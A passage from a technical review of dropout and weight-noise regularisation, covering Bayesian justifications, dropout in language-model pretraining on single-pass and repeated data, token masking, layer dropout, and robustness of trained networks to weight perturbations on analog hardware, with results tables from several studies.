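plus a constant. Raising σ² from 0.25 to 1, which corresponds to raising the drop rate from 0.2 to 0.5, increases this reward by 0.73. Training accepts the extra noise on a weight if it raises the total loss over the training set by less than that.

The program can learn one noise level per layer, per unit or per weight. Kingma and colleagues capped σ² at 1 because larger values made the gradients so noisy that training got stuck.

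Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 compared learned and fixed noise in networks of several sizes. Learned noise performed as well as or better than fixed Gaussian dropout and binary dropout in every case. The advantage was largest in small networks, where the standard drop rates were too high and the learned rates were much lower. This is a practical benefit, though tuning the drop rate to the size of the network could provide some of it.

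The Bayesian justification is weaker than the experimental results. The best version in the paper's tests divided the KL term by three, which the derivation doesn't support. In the version that reproduces Gaussian dropout exactly, only the random factors get a Bayesian treatment, while training fits the weights θ by maximum likelihood.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani later raised the more basic objection that the log-uniform prior generally doesn't lead to a valid posterior. The prior gives the same mass to weights between 0.01 and 0.1, between 0.001 and 0.01, and so on towards zero. Making an already tiny weight ten times smaller hardly changes the network's predictions, so the data can't rule out any of these ranges. There are infinitely many of them, and their total mass is infinite. A probability distribution must have a finite total, so there is no true posterior for the method to approximate.

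Cutting the prior off at a minimum weight size would make the total finite, and computers do this anyway because they store numbers with limited precision. But a smaller cut-off then puts more of the posterior near zero, regardless of the data. Learned noise levels can still be useful for regularisation, but the log-uniform prior does not justify reading them as measures of uncertainty in the weights.

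## When dropout improves generalisation and when it hurts

The right amount of noise depends on how much training data the network has. Srivastava and colleagues showed this by training the same digit classifier on random samples of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 MNIST images. The network always had hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 units, and dropout always kept half of the hidden units and 80% of the pixels. Dropout did not improve the test error with 100 or 500 images. As the number of images increased further, its benefit grew up to a point and then shrank.

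They suggest that dropout fails to prevent overfitting on 500 images because the network's roughly four million weights can memorise that many even with half of its units missing. They also suggest that dropout helps less when images are plentiful because the network already overfits less.

### Overfitting against underfitting

Dropout also has a cost, because it pulls the trained network away from the best fit to the data. As a made-up example, take a model with one weight and one feature that always equals 1. The true weight is 1, and each label is 1 plus a random error of variance 10. With N examples, least squares sets the weight to the average label, which has an expected squared error of 10/N. Dropout multiplies this estimate by the keep probability p, as the section on penalties showed, so the expected squared error becomes

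(1 − p)² + p² × 10/N.

The error has two terms, the underfitting that dropout causes and the overfitting that remains. With p = 0.5 and ten examples, dropout halves the error from 1 to 0.5. With 30 examples it makes no difference. With 1,000 examples it raises the error from 0.01 to about 0.25, because more data reduces only the overfitting. The best keep probability is N/(N + 10), which rises from 0.5 with ten examples to 0.99 with 1,000.

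This model explains why the benefit of dropout declines with more data, but not why dropout failed with 100 images, because a single weight can't memorise individual examples the way four million weights can.

Image recognition moved away from dropout partly because other methods reduced overfitting. Data augmentation, for example, used random crops and flips to create many slightly different versions of each training image. The ImageNet networks of 2012 used dropout in their large fully connected layers, which held most of their weights. The residual networks (ResNets) of 2015 had only one fully connected layer, the output layer.

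Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015, rescales each unit's values using their mean and variance over the current batch. A unit's output for one image therefore depends on which other images are in the batch, which acts as noise. Ioffe and Szegedy found that they could weaken or remove dropout in networks with batch normalisation. The two methods can also interfere, because dropout inflates the variances that batch normalisation stores during training and still uses after dropout is off. In the ResNet-18 comparison by Xie and colleagues, binary dropout hardly changed the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

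### One pass through the text

Developers have trained many large language models on most of their text only once. Each batch is then new to the model, so the loss on it, measured without dropout and before the update, estimates the loss on unseen text. There is almost no gap between training and test performance for a regulariser to close, so dropout can help only if it improves optimisation.

Dropout rates in language models fell as datasets grew. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace the decline from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.3 in the original Transformer of 2017, 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and no reported dropout in LLaMA. However, only the larger Transformer used 0.3, and only for translating English into German. The base version used 0.1, as did the larger one for English into French, so the fall after 2017 was less steady than these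 figures suggest. Google later released a revised T5 pretrained without dropout, and recommended switching dropout back on for fine-tuning.

Liu, Bauer and Manning tested whether dropout still helps when a model makes a single pass over its training data. They trained BERT, which learns to fill in masked words, at drop rates of 0 and 0.1 on a 10-billion-token sample of web text. They also trained two Pythia models, which learn to predict the next token, at rates of 0 and 0.3. These models had 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

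The models without dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text. The Pythia models without dropout also did better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. BERT without dropout scored higher on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and marginally higher on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all the BERT models with dropout on for both tasks, so the differences come from pretraining. In the larger Pythia model, a drop rate of 0.15 reduced performance less than 0.3 did, averaged over three runs.

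The result for the larger Pythia model may overstate how much dropout harms ordinary training. Liu and colleagues trained the model on batches of only four sequences, so its gradients were very noisy even without dropout. The extra noise may do less harm when each batch has hundreds of sequences.

*Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (Zhuang Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had given a reason to expect some benefit. It reports that dropout at the start of training makes the gradients from different batches point in more similar directions. Image classifiers too small to overfit reached a lower final training loss when dropout was used only early in training. Liu, Bauer and Manning tried this on Pythia, switching dropout off after 35% of training, but the models still did worse than those trained without it. The two results don't contradict each other, because the image classifiers made hundreds of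 passes through their data, and the Pythia test covered only one cut-off point.

### Dropout and editing facts

Liu and colleagues also asked whether dropout changes how a model stores facts. If dropout leads a network to keep several independent copies of a fact, changing that fact requires changing every copy. They tested this on the BERT models with ParaRel, a collection of facts each phrased in several ways. They shuffled the answers within each type of fact, trained the models to give the new answers on 95% of the phrasings, and tested them on the rest.

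Dropout can affect how easily a model can be edited after pretraining. The editing method MEND trains a small auxiliary network to turn the gradient for a desired answer into a change to the model's weights. After enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often on models without dropout, and the difference was statistically clear over five seeds. ReFT, which leaves the weights alone and learns to adjust the activations in a few layers, worked equally well on models with and without dropout.

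If dropout spreads facts across more weights, that would explain the MEND result, but Liu and colleagues did not look for the extra copies directly. They attribute the ReFT result to the method editing separate directions in the activations, which makes the distance between stored related facts matter less. That explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results.

### Many passes over the same text

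Good text is becoming scarce compared with computing power, so developers now repeat some of it in training. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, tested how this repetition changes the value of dropout. They fixed the total number of training tokens and varied how many were distinct, so some models saw every token once and others saw a small set dozens of times. They tried drop rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. High rates hurt when there was little repetition, but greatly reduced the damage from heavy repetition. The models and the total amount of training were the same, so repetition must have caused the change in dropout's effect.

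The size of the network also matters. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, leaving most weights inactive for that token. Ordinary models with 80 million parameters could repeat their data about eight times with little harm. Mixtures with the same number of active parameters began to suffer at four repetitions and were worse than the ordinary models at 32. The damage depended on the total number of weights, including inactive ones, which is consistent with the idea that the problem is capacity to memorise. With strong dropout, mixtures of experts could outperform ordinary models even after 64 repetitions, though no regulariser matched training on new text.

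Jha and colleagues also removed one expert at a time from the trained models and measured how much the loss rose. Repetition made the models depend more on single experts, and dropout reduced this dependence. This is better evidence about co-adaptation than pictures of features because it measures dependence directly, but it doesn't show that the lower dependence caused the lower loss.

Continuous noise had no clear effect in the same study. Jha and colleagues multiplied the router's inputs by random factors, which ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 at the strongest setting. Even then, the factors had a variance of 0.053, the same as for dropping about 5% of units. Because the noise was this weak and only the router received it, the test provides little evidence about continuous noise in general.

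Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, compared dropout with stronger weight decay on repeated data. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Without dropout and with the usual weight decay of 0.1, validation loss began to rise after about 28 passes, and accuracy on reading and common-sense tests began to fall after about 84.

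A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token separately. Dropout in the MLP layers worked best:

| Training method | Average of six tests | LAMBADA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1, no dropout | 46.83% | 44.05% | 47.38% |
| Weight decay 0.5, no dropout | 49.95% | 50.82% | 49.77% |
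| Weight decay 0.1, MLP drop rate 0.1 | 51.30% | 56.63% | 50.23% |

More than two thirds of dropout's lead over stronger weight decay comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On the other five tests the average difference is less than half a point, and the results don't show how much scores vary between runs. The advantage of either regulariser over the baseline is much more convincing than the difference between them.

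A drop rate of 0.3 in the MLP layers also worked well, but 0.5 was too high. In the attention layers, a drop rate of 0.1 stopped the validation loss from rising but hardly improved the test scores. Gao and colleagues conclude that attention dropout may not make training more data-efficient.

Dropout may also help in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model particular skills. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model with 135 million parameters kept more of what post-training had taught it, for a given amount of new learning during later fine-tuning, when post-training had used dropout.

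### Can stronger weight decay replace dropout?

Gao and colleagues tried weight decay only up to 0.5, where the results were still improving. Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay for repeated training on 200 million tokens was between 0.8 and 3.2, up to about 30 times the usual 0.1. Better-tuned weight decay might therefore have matched dropout in the table above.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tuning can improve a model that already uses mild dropout. A model with 257 million parameters, trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens, reached a validation loss of 3.88 with weight decay of 0.1 and 3.42 with weight decay of 1.6. The second run also used 16 passes instead of 8 and a learning rate five times higher, so the improvement can't be attributed to weight decay alone. Both runs used a drop rate of 0.1, so mild dropout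 wasn't enough by itself to reach the lower loss.

This doesn't mean Gao and colleagues should have used weight decay this strong. Xu and colleagues found that the best weight decay for a model with 140 million parameters fell from 0.8 with 100 million tokens to 0.2 with 400 million. Gao and colleagues had about five tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than three in Xu and colleagues' 400-million-token setting. But they also made many more passes over their data, which may call for more regularisation.

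Jha and colleagues found that weight decay hardly mattered, but they tried only values from 0.05 to 0.4. Their study and the one by Gao and colleagues each varied one regulariser and kept the other fixed, and Xu and colleagues tuned weight decay with the drop rate fixed at 0.1. A proper test would tune dropout, weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data together. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of dropout's gain in language models would remain if weight decay were well tuned.

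In older LSTM experiments by Wei and colleagues, dropout lowered perplexity far more than the best L2 penalty did. The same may not hold for transformers, which have a different architecture.

Results from diffusion language models are a reason for caution about the benefits of noise. These models learn to restore randomly masked tokens, so noise is part of their training task. Earlier research found that they coped with repeated data better than ordinary models that predict the next token. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with weak weight decay, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the ordinary model isn't necessarily better, but the diffusion model no longer had a large advantage.

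Strong weight decay involves the same trade-off as dropout. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits a loss formula in which one coefficient measures overfitting to repeated data. Strong weight decay reduced this coefficient by about 70% but raised the loss in single-pass training. Even ordinary weight decay may be unnecessary in a single pass. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), billion-parameter models converged faster without it on 96 billion new tokens. With 96 passes over 1 billion tokens, weight decay improved final results even for diffusion models, which resist overfitting.

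Batch size also affects how much regularisation a model needs. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 1 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. The best loss was 3.124 with batches of 512 sequences and 2.977 with batches of 64. Min attributes the improvement partly to the noisier gradients of small batches. At the smaller batch size, weight decay needed little tuning, and 0.3 remained best throughout.

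This resembles dropout's implicit effect, which comes from gradient noise. If small batches already supply useful noise, dropout may have less to add, and differences in batch size could explain some of the disagreement between studies. But noise isn't the whole explanation. Batches of 16 had even noisier gradients than batches of 64, yet they gave a higher validation loss despite a lower training loss. Min also added structured noise to the gradients of large batches to try to recover the benefit, but got no clear and consistent improvement.

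### Noise on the input tokens

Another option is to disturb the text itself. Xu and colleagues randomly replaced tokens with a special mask token and trained the model on both the clean text x and the masked text x̃, using the loss

L(x) + 0.4 L(x̃).

For each sequence, they masked a random share of the tokens, between zero and one half. The model still had to predict the original next token. Unlike dropout, which removes parts of the network's internal representation, masking removes whole tokens from the context.

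Masking helped even after Xu and colleagues had tuned weight decay. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, it lowered the average loss over five seeds from 3.347 to 3.317. The loss fell for every seed and every model size, but by only about 0.006 in the smallest models, which had 72 million parameters. They estimate that, with 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data. Each training step needs a second pass through the network, so masking suits developers with spare computing power but limited text.

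The largest improvement on a standard test was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where masking raised accuracy from 45.1% to 55.3%. Random guessing gets 50%, so neither model could do the task well. The consistent gains in validation loss are stronger evidence that masking helps.

The type of input noise matters too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared masking with replacing tokens by random ones from the vocabulary. They used a model with 150 million parameters and only 75 million training tokens:

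| Input noise | Lowest validation loss | Passes needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% of tokens masked | 3.910 | 28 |
| 5% of tokens replaced | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15% of tokens replaced | 3.841 | 28 |

Replacing tokens with random ones was clearly better than masking them at the same rate. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a mask token marks where a token is missing, whereas the model has to use context to detect that a random token is wrong. They used weight decay of only 0.033, so stronger weight decay might remove some of these gains.

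Gao and colleagues found that dropping 10% of the input tokens did not fully prevent overfitting, while dropping 30% or 50% did. The most data-efficient version drew a different drop rate between 0 and 1 for each sequence. Its loss was higher at first but later fell faster than with any fixed rate they tried.

### Dropping whole layers

Ordinary dropout rarely saves computation, because hardware still processes the zeros. Layer dropout, also called stochastic depth, skips whole layers, so it can make training cheaper. A transformer layer adds its result to its input, turning h into h + f(h). If the program skips the layer, h passes through unchanged. With a drop rate of q, a layer that stays in place computes

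h + f(h)/(1 − q),

so the average over the masks is correct.

In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,400 experiments with models of 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters, most of them with 20 training tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and batch size for different drop rates, and found that dividing by 1 − q let them use nearly the same settings for all but very high rates. Choosing separately for each sequence which layers to skip worked better than making one choice for a whole batch, as Wan and colleagues had found for DropConnect masks.

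A constant drop rate of 0.1 in every layer raised the validation loss by 1.3% to 1.6%, which agrees with the single-pass results for ordinary dropout. The loss rose less with a schedule in which the drop rate increases steadily from zero in the first layer to a maximum in the last, and all the rates fall to zero during training. If q_max is the initial rate in the last layer, the average over layers and training steps is q_max/4, so q_max = 0.4 gives an average rate of 0.1 and training uses 10% less computation. With this setting, the loss rose by 0.8% in the smallest model and by 0.1% in one with 906 million parameters.

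The larger models used more aggressive rates:

| | 1.8 billion, no dropout | 1.8 billion, q_max = 0.6 | 3.9 billion, no dropout | 3.9 billion, q_max = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation saved | – | 15% | – | 20% |
| Validation loss, all layers | 1.849 | 1.836 | 1.732 | 1.745 |
| Loss without every other layer | 4.260 | 2.282 | 6.446 | 2.129 |
| Loss without the last quarter of layers | 3.943 | 2.329 | 3.834 | 2.143 |

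With all layers in place, layer dropout improved one model by 0.013 and made the other worse by the same amount, so its effect on accuracy seems close to neutral. At two smaller sizes, it tied with the model without dropout at 503 million parameters and improved on it by only 0.002 at 906 million, although Elhoushi and colleagues say that it beat both models while saving 5% of the computation. The model with 8.2 billion parameters saved 25%, but it had no counterpart without dropout, so we can't tell from its loss whether the method preserved accuracy.

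The schedule resembles early dropout, which did not help in the Pythia experiments, but it also protects the first layers and reduces the drop rate gradually instead of switching it off at once. These differences could matter. The results also differ less than the papers' titles suggest, because neither study found a large gain in accuracy from dropout in a single pass. Saving computation is a better reason to use layer dropout.

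Elhoushi and colleagues also plotted loss against computation, and for most of training the runs with layer dropout had lower loss for the same computation. This is encouraging, but the fairest comparison would be with an ordinary run planned for the smaller budget from the start. That run would normally lower its learning rate sooner, and might end with a better loss than the longer ordinary run had after the same computation.

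The networks trained with layer dropout tolerated missing layers far better, even though the drop rate had fallen to zero by the end of training. But with every other layer removed, the model with 3.9 billion parameters had a loss of 2.129, slightly worse than the 2.110 of a complete model with 503 million parameters. Someone who only needs a small model would therefore do better to train a small one from the start.

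Skipping layers is more useful when the full model remains available. In self-speculative decoding, a subset of the layers quickly drafts several tokens, and the whole model then checks them together. This sped up text generation by a factor of 1.54 in the 3.9-billion-parameter model trained with layer dropout, compared with 1.02 in the one trained without it.

### Weight noise and clean accuracy

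Few experiments directly compare dropout and weight noise on undisturbed test accuracy. The closest are the DropConnect experiments by Wan and colleagues, in which neither method did better overall, but both methods used binary masks. Most of the evidence on continuous weight noise comes from separate experiments. Sung and colleagues raised accuracy slightly with paired weight noise, while Jacobson and colleagues lowered it with strong weight noise.

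These results don't show whether weight noise or dropout works better, because the networks, the data and the amounts of noise all differ. There is some reason to expect similar accuracy from dropout and multiplicative weight noise, since their penalties have the same form in the previous section's toy network. A useful experiment would tune the strength of each kind of noise separately on the same network and data, and include a baseline with well-tuned weight decay and no noise.

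## Robustness to changes in the weights

Two networks with the same test accuracy can react very differently when their weights change. To measure this, we add random noise of a stated size to a trained network's weights and record its test accuracy without further training. The result depends on the particular noise drawn, so we repeat this with fresh draws and call the average the network's perturbed accuracy at that noise level. Jacobson and colleagues used ten draws for each of three separately trained networks. At the strongest noise they tested, accuracy typically varied by about three percentage points from draw to draw.

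Weights change by accident on analog chips, and engineers also change them deliberately. Quantisation saves memory by rounding weights to a few allowed values. If the 16 values available with four bits are evenly spaced between −m and m, where m is the largest weight, the rounding errors have a standard deviation of about 0.04m. With eight bits, this falls to about 0.002m. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole units, which changes the affected weights much more.

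### Choosing the scale of the noise

Noise of one fixed size would make comparisons between networks meaningless. A classifier's answer depends only on which class has the highest score. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so no answer changes, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is now only half as large relative to the weights. *A Diffractive Neural Network with Weight-Noise-Injection Training* (2020) points out that training with fixed-size noise can push ordinary networks towards large weights for this reason. (The toy network in the section on weight noise couldn't escape in this way, because its output had to equal 1.)

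Measures of flatness have a similar problem. Dinh and colleagues argued in 2017 that one can make a minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes, so sharpness alone can't determine generalisation. For example, the tenfold rescaling of one hidden unit in the first section leaves every output of the small network unchanged but raises the sum of its curvatures from 27.5 to about 230.

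The usual response is to measure changes relative to the size of the weights. Jacobson and colleagues scale the noise by the largest weight in each filter. If that weight is 0.5 and σ is 0.07, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035. (Their printed formula scales the variance instead, but they describe the noise as a fixed fraction of the weight's size, which requires scaling the standard deviation.) Relative noise suits analog chips, which map the weights onto a limited range of conductances. *NeFT* (2023) similarly states its noise as a fraction of a memory device's maximum conductance.

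Jacobson and colleagues write that simple rescaling can't reduce the effect of this noise, which is true if we rescale a whole layer evenly, but not if we rescale one unit. In the small network, noise with σ = 0.1 on the two output weights gives the output a standard deviation of 0.32. After the tenfold rescaling of the first hidden unit, it is 1.5. Noise proportional to each weight gives 0.30 before and after, but it hardly moves a weight near zero, which on a real chip may be as inaccurate as a large one. Relative noise therefore answers the objection only for the rescalings that leave its effect unchanged, and the most suitable version depends on the hardware.

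### Training with more noise than the test

The first section gave a few accuracies for the ResNet-18 networks that Jacobson and colleagues, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, trained on CIFAR-100 with Gaussian weight noise. The full results cover seven levels of training noise and five of test noise:

| Training noise | No test noise | Test noise 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
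| None | 79.31% | 77.24% | 71.95% | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| 0.02 | 78.86% | 77.64% | 75.77% | 67.11% | 50.12% |
| 0.03 | 78.96% | 77.57% | 75.82% | 67.97% | 52.57% |
| 0.05 | 78.69% | 77.65% | 76.26% | 70.43% | 56.55% |
| 0.06 | 78.04% | 77.15% | 75.97% | 71.04% | 59.27% |
| 0.07 | 77.17% | 76.32% | 75.18% | 70.51% | 59.39% |
| 0.08 | 77.05% | 76.24% | 75.15% | 70.96% | 61.36% |

Training with a little noise improves accuracy on noisy weights by more than it reduces accuracy on clean ones. Training noise of 0.02 lowers accuracy by less than half a point on clean weights and raises it by almost 11 points at a test noise of 0.05. The strongest training noise lowers accuracy by 2.3 points on clean weights and raises it by 14.3 points at a test noise of 0.07.

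At every nonzero level of test noise, the best training noise was stronger than the test noise. Its advantage over training with noise equal to the test noise was only 0.01 points at a test noise of 0.02, which is too small to be meaningful, but it grew to 0.4 points at 0.03, 0.6 at 0.05 and 2.0 at 0.07. The advantages at 0.05 and 0.07 are more than twice the standard deviation between training runs, although each setting had only three trained networks. The best training noise for a test noise of 0.07 may be higher than 0.08, the strongest constant noise tested.

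This result differs from the earlier rule of matching training noise to the hardware's noise. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) found that networks on CIFAR-10 generally did best when trained with about as much noise as they were tested with. The two results are similar at low noise, where the Sandia networks also did nearly as well with matched noise.

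Too much noise can make training fail. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports a test of MobileBERT, a small language model, on questions about short passages. The score measures how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. It rose from 87.5 with training noise of 0.02 to 89.3 with 0.067, then fell to 87.4 with 0.09, and training collapsed at 0.12.

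Jacobson and colleagues explain the advantage of extra noise with a bound on the loss. If σ_train is larger than σ_test and both are small, then with high probability

test loss at noise σ_test ≤ training loss at noise σ_train + h(‖w‖²/σ_train²),

where both losses are averages over the noise and h is an increasing function. An existing theorem gives this bound for the test loss at σ_train. If the curvatures of the test loss have a positive sum, the test loss rises with the noise, so the loss at the weaker σ_test must be lower still. Raising σ_train increases the first term on the right but reduces the second, so the lowest bound can occur where σ_train exceeds σ_test.

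The bound is too loose to predict how much noise to use. With k weights and n training examples, h is approximately

√((k/4n) ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ_train²))).

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. Even if the noise were as large as a typical weight, h would be about 6, while assigning equal probability to all 100 classes gives a loss of 4.6.

The experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, are more convincing, because they separate fitting the training images from generalising to new ones. The table gives accuracy with a noise of 0.05 on the weights:

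| Training noise | Perturbed accuracy, training images | Perturbed accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 72.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.04 | 82.0% | 48.8% |
| 0.05 | 78.8% | 48.5% |
| 0.06 | 77.0% | 50.7% |
| 0.08 | 68.5% | 54.3% |

Of these five networks, the one trained with noise of 0.08 did worst on the training images and best on the test images. The extra noise therefore didn't help it find weights that fit the training data more robustly. Like dropout, the extra noise reduced overfitting, but here the overfitting was to the training loss under noise.

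Overfitting of this kind can appear while accuracy on clean weights is still improving. When Jacobson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 without weight noise, its clean accuracy kept rising until training converged, but its accuracy at a test noise of 0.05 peaked earlier and then declined. With strong training noise, accuracy under test noise levelled off and didn't decline.

The researchers reported each network at the epoch with the highest perturbed accuracy on the test images. This makes all the figures somewhat optimistic, and it probably helped the networks trained without noise the most, because their perturbed accuracy had dropped further from its peak by the end of training. If they chose the epoch separately for each noise level, the figures in one row of the first table may come from different stages of training.

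### Random changes and worst-case changes

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains against the worst small change to the weights instead of an average one. It minimises

max L(w + ε) over all changes ε of length at most ρ.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so SAM takes one step of length ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then computes the gradient again at that point and uses it to update the original weights.

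The worst change to the weights can raise the loss far more than a random change of the same length. Suppose the right answer for the small network had been 3.5, so that it fitted perfectly. Moving its six weights by a total distance of 0.1 in the worst direction would raise the loss by 0.14. A random move of that length would raise it by 0.023 on average, because only one of the six independent directions affects the loss. In a network with millions of weights and a few steep directions, the ratio can be much larger.

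Jacobson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with SAM at several values of ρ. On clean weights, the best SAM network reached 81.15%, higher than any network in the table above. The next table compares the best setting of each method for each level of test noise. In the ramped versions, the disturbance started at zero and grew during training.

| Test noise | Weight noise, constant | Weight noise, ramped | SAM, constant | SAM, ramped |
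|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.65% | 78.26% | 79.12% | 79.49% |
| 0.03 | 76.26% | 77.00% | 76.82% | 77.61% |
| 0.05 | 71.04% | 72.43% | 66.51% | 68.11% |
| 0.07 | 61.36% | 65.27% | 53.61% | 60.24% |

SAM did best at low test noise but much worse than the best method at high noise. Its advantage at a test noise of 0.02 seems to come largely from better ordinary generalisation, since the SAM networks with the highest perturbed accuracy also tended to have the highest accuracy on clean weights. Training with random weight noise can improve robustness while lowering clean accuracy somewhat. SAM didn't offer this trade-off, because a larger ρ eventually lowered both. With ρ = 0.8, accuracy was 72.34% on clean weights and 19.02% at a test noise of 0.07.

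Jacobson and colleagues attribute the failure to vanishing gradients. Large SAM steps quickly lead training into flat regions where the loss is still high. The gradients there are small, so the weights hardly move and never reach a low loss. In their measurements, gradients were much smaller under SAM than under random weight noise, especially early in training, and the weights moved a much shorter total distance.

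Ramping the disturbance reduces this problem. In the better of two schedules for weight noise, the variance at step t is

σ_t² = σ_max² (t/T)²

until step T, and constant afterwards. (Jacobson and colleagues call this schedule quadratic, but the standard deviation rises in a straight line.) The best ramp for weight noise lasted a little over half of training, while the best one for SAM lasted about a quarter.

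At a test noise of 0.07, the ramp improved the result for weight noise by about four points. Roughly half of this came from the ramp itself, since ramping up to 0.08 gave 63.3% and constant noise of 0.08 gave 61.4%. Ramping up to 0.10 added another two points, but ramping up to 0.12 lost them. No network was trained with constant noise of 0.10, so the second improvement may not need a ramp. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, that raising the noise gradually improved training for analog chips.

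The shape of the noise mattered little, as with dropout masks. When the test noise followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, networks trained with Gaussian noise reached 68.0% at the strongest setting. Those trained with Laplace noise reached 68.3%, and those trained without noise reached 54.1%.

Jacobson and colleagues also simulated inference on two kinds of analog memory, RRAM and SONOS. The RRAM errors were about ten times as large.

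| Training method | RRAM | SONOS |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 65.6% | 79.3% |
| SAM, best constant setting | 68.4% | 80.3% |
| SAM, ramped | 66.2% | 80.8% |
| Weight noise, best constant setting | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Weight noise, ramped | 74.3% | 78.9% |

Training with weight noise raised accuracy by almost nine points on RRAM but slightly lowered it on SONOS, although Jacobson and colleagues say that both weight noise and SAM improved robustness on the simulated hardware. Weight noise is worth using only if the chip's errors are large enough. SAM was the better choice on SONOS, the more accurate device.

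### Does dropout find flatter minima?

None of these networks used dropout. The evidence that dropout also makes networks robust to weight changes is mostly indirect, and much of it concerns flatness.

Zhang, Zhou and Xu (2021), in *Dropout in training neural networks*, trained four networks with and without dropout. They used the whole training set for every gradient, so that noise from small batches couldn't affect the result. Then they drew a random direction in the space of weights and rescaled each filter's part of it to the length of that filter's weights. They plotted the loss as the weights moved along this direction, which is a version of the relative measurement described above. In all four cases, the loss curve was flatter for the network trained with dropout, which also had the higher test accuracy:

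| Network and training data | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| VGG-9, 2,048 CIFAR-10 images | 59.2% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 34.1% | 54.7% |
| Transformer, 2,048 Multi30k translation examples | 34.7% | 49.3% |

The plots support the claim about flatness, but they show the loss instead of accuracy with perturbed weights, so we can't compare the effect with the 14-point gain from weight noise in the Sandia study. The networks without dropout were also unusually weak. With small batches and augmented images, Sung and colleagues reached 68.0% with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 without dropout, twice the accuracy in the table. Small batches also add gradient noise, so dropout may make less difference to flatness in ordinary training.

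Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation. They recorded the weights over 3,000 training steps, and separately computed 3,000 gradients with different dropout masks while holding the weights fixed. The random variation was larger in directions where the loss rose steeply. Dropout therefore disturbs the weights most in the directions where a minimum is narrowest, which should help them leave it for a wider one. For networks with dropout only in the last hidden layer and units such as ReLU, they derive that the pattern of this noise closely resembles the Hessian. Zhang and Xu's 2022 study also found flatter minima with dropout.

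Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Expansion*, studied a different property of the minimum. They treat the weights of a layer as random numbers scattered around the trained solution, in a region where the training loss stays nearly the same. If Σ is the covariance matrix of these numbers, their weight volume is

det(Σ) / (product of the diagonal entries of Σ).

It lies between 0 and 1. For two weights with correlation r, it equals 1 − r², so it is 1 if they vary independently and 0.19 if r = 0.9.

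To estimate weight volume, Jin and colleagues repeatedly added noise to the weights, trained briefly at a low learning rate, and kept the results whose loss was close to the original. In VGG16, a convolutional network, dropout raised the weight volume from 0.05 to 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.06 to 0.14 on CIFAR-100. The gap between test and training loss fell from 0.87 to 0.30 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.75 to 1.27 on CIFAR-100. As the drop rate rose from 0 to 0.45 in steps of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, the gap fell steadily from 0.86 to 0.16. Jin and colleagues also trained 864 networks with varied settings. In most comparisons, a measure that included weight volume predicted the gap better than the older measures they tried.

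However, weight volume doesn't measure robustness to weight noise, because dividing by the diagonal entries removes the information about how far each weight can move. Two minima can both have a volume of 1 even if the loss rises a hundred times faster in one than in the other. The results show that dropout makes the tolerable errors in different weights less correlated, but not that it lets the network tolerate larger errors.

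Jin and colleagues also trained networks with random noise on the weights and report that these networks generalised worse than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence against weight noise, because they deliberately selected cases in which the noise had reduced the weight volume.

### Surviving deletions and surviving noise

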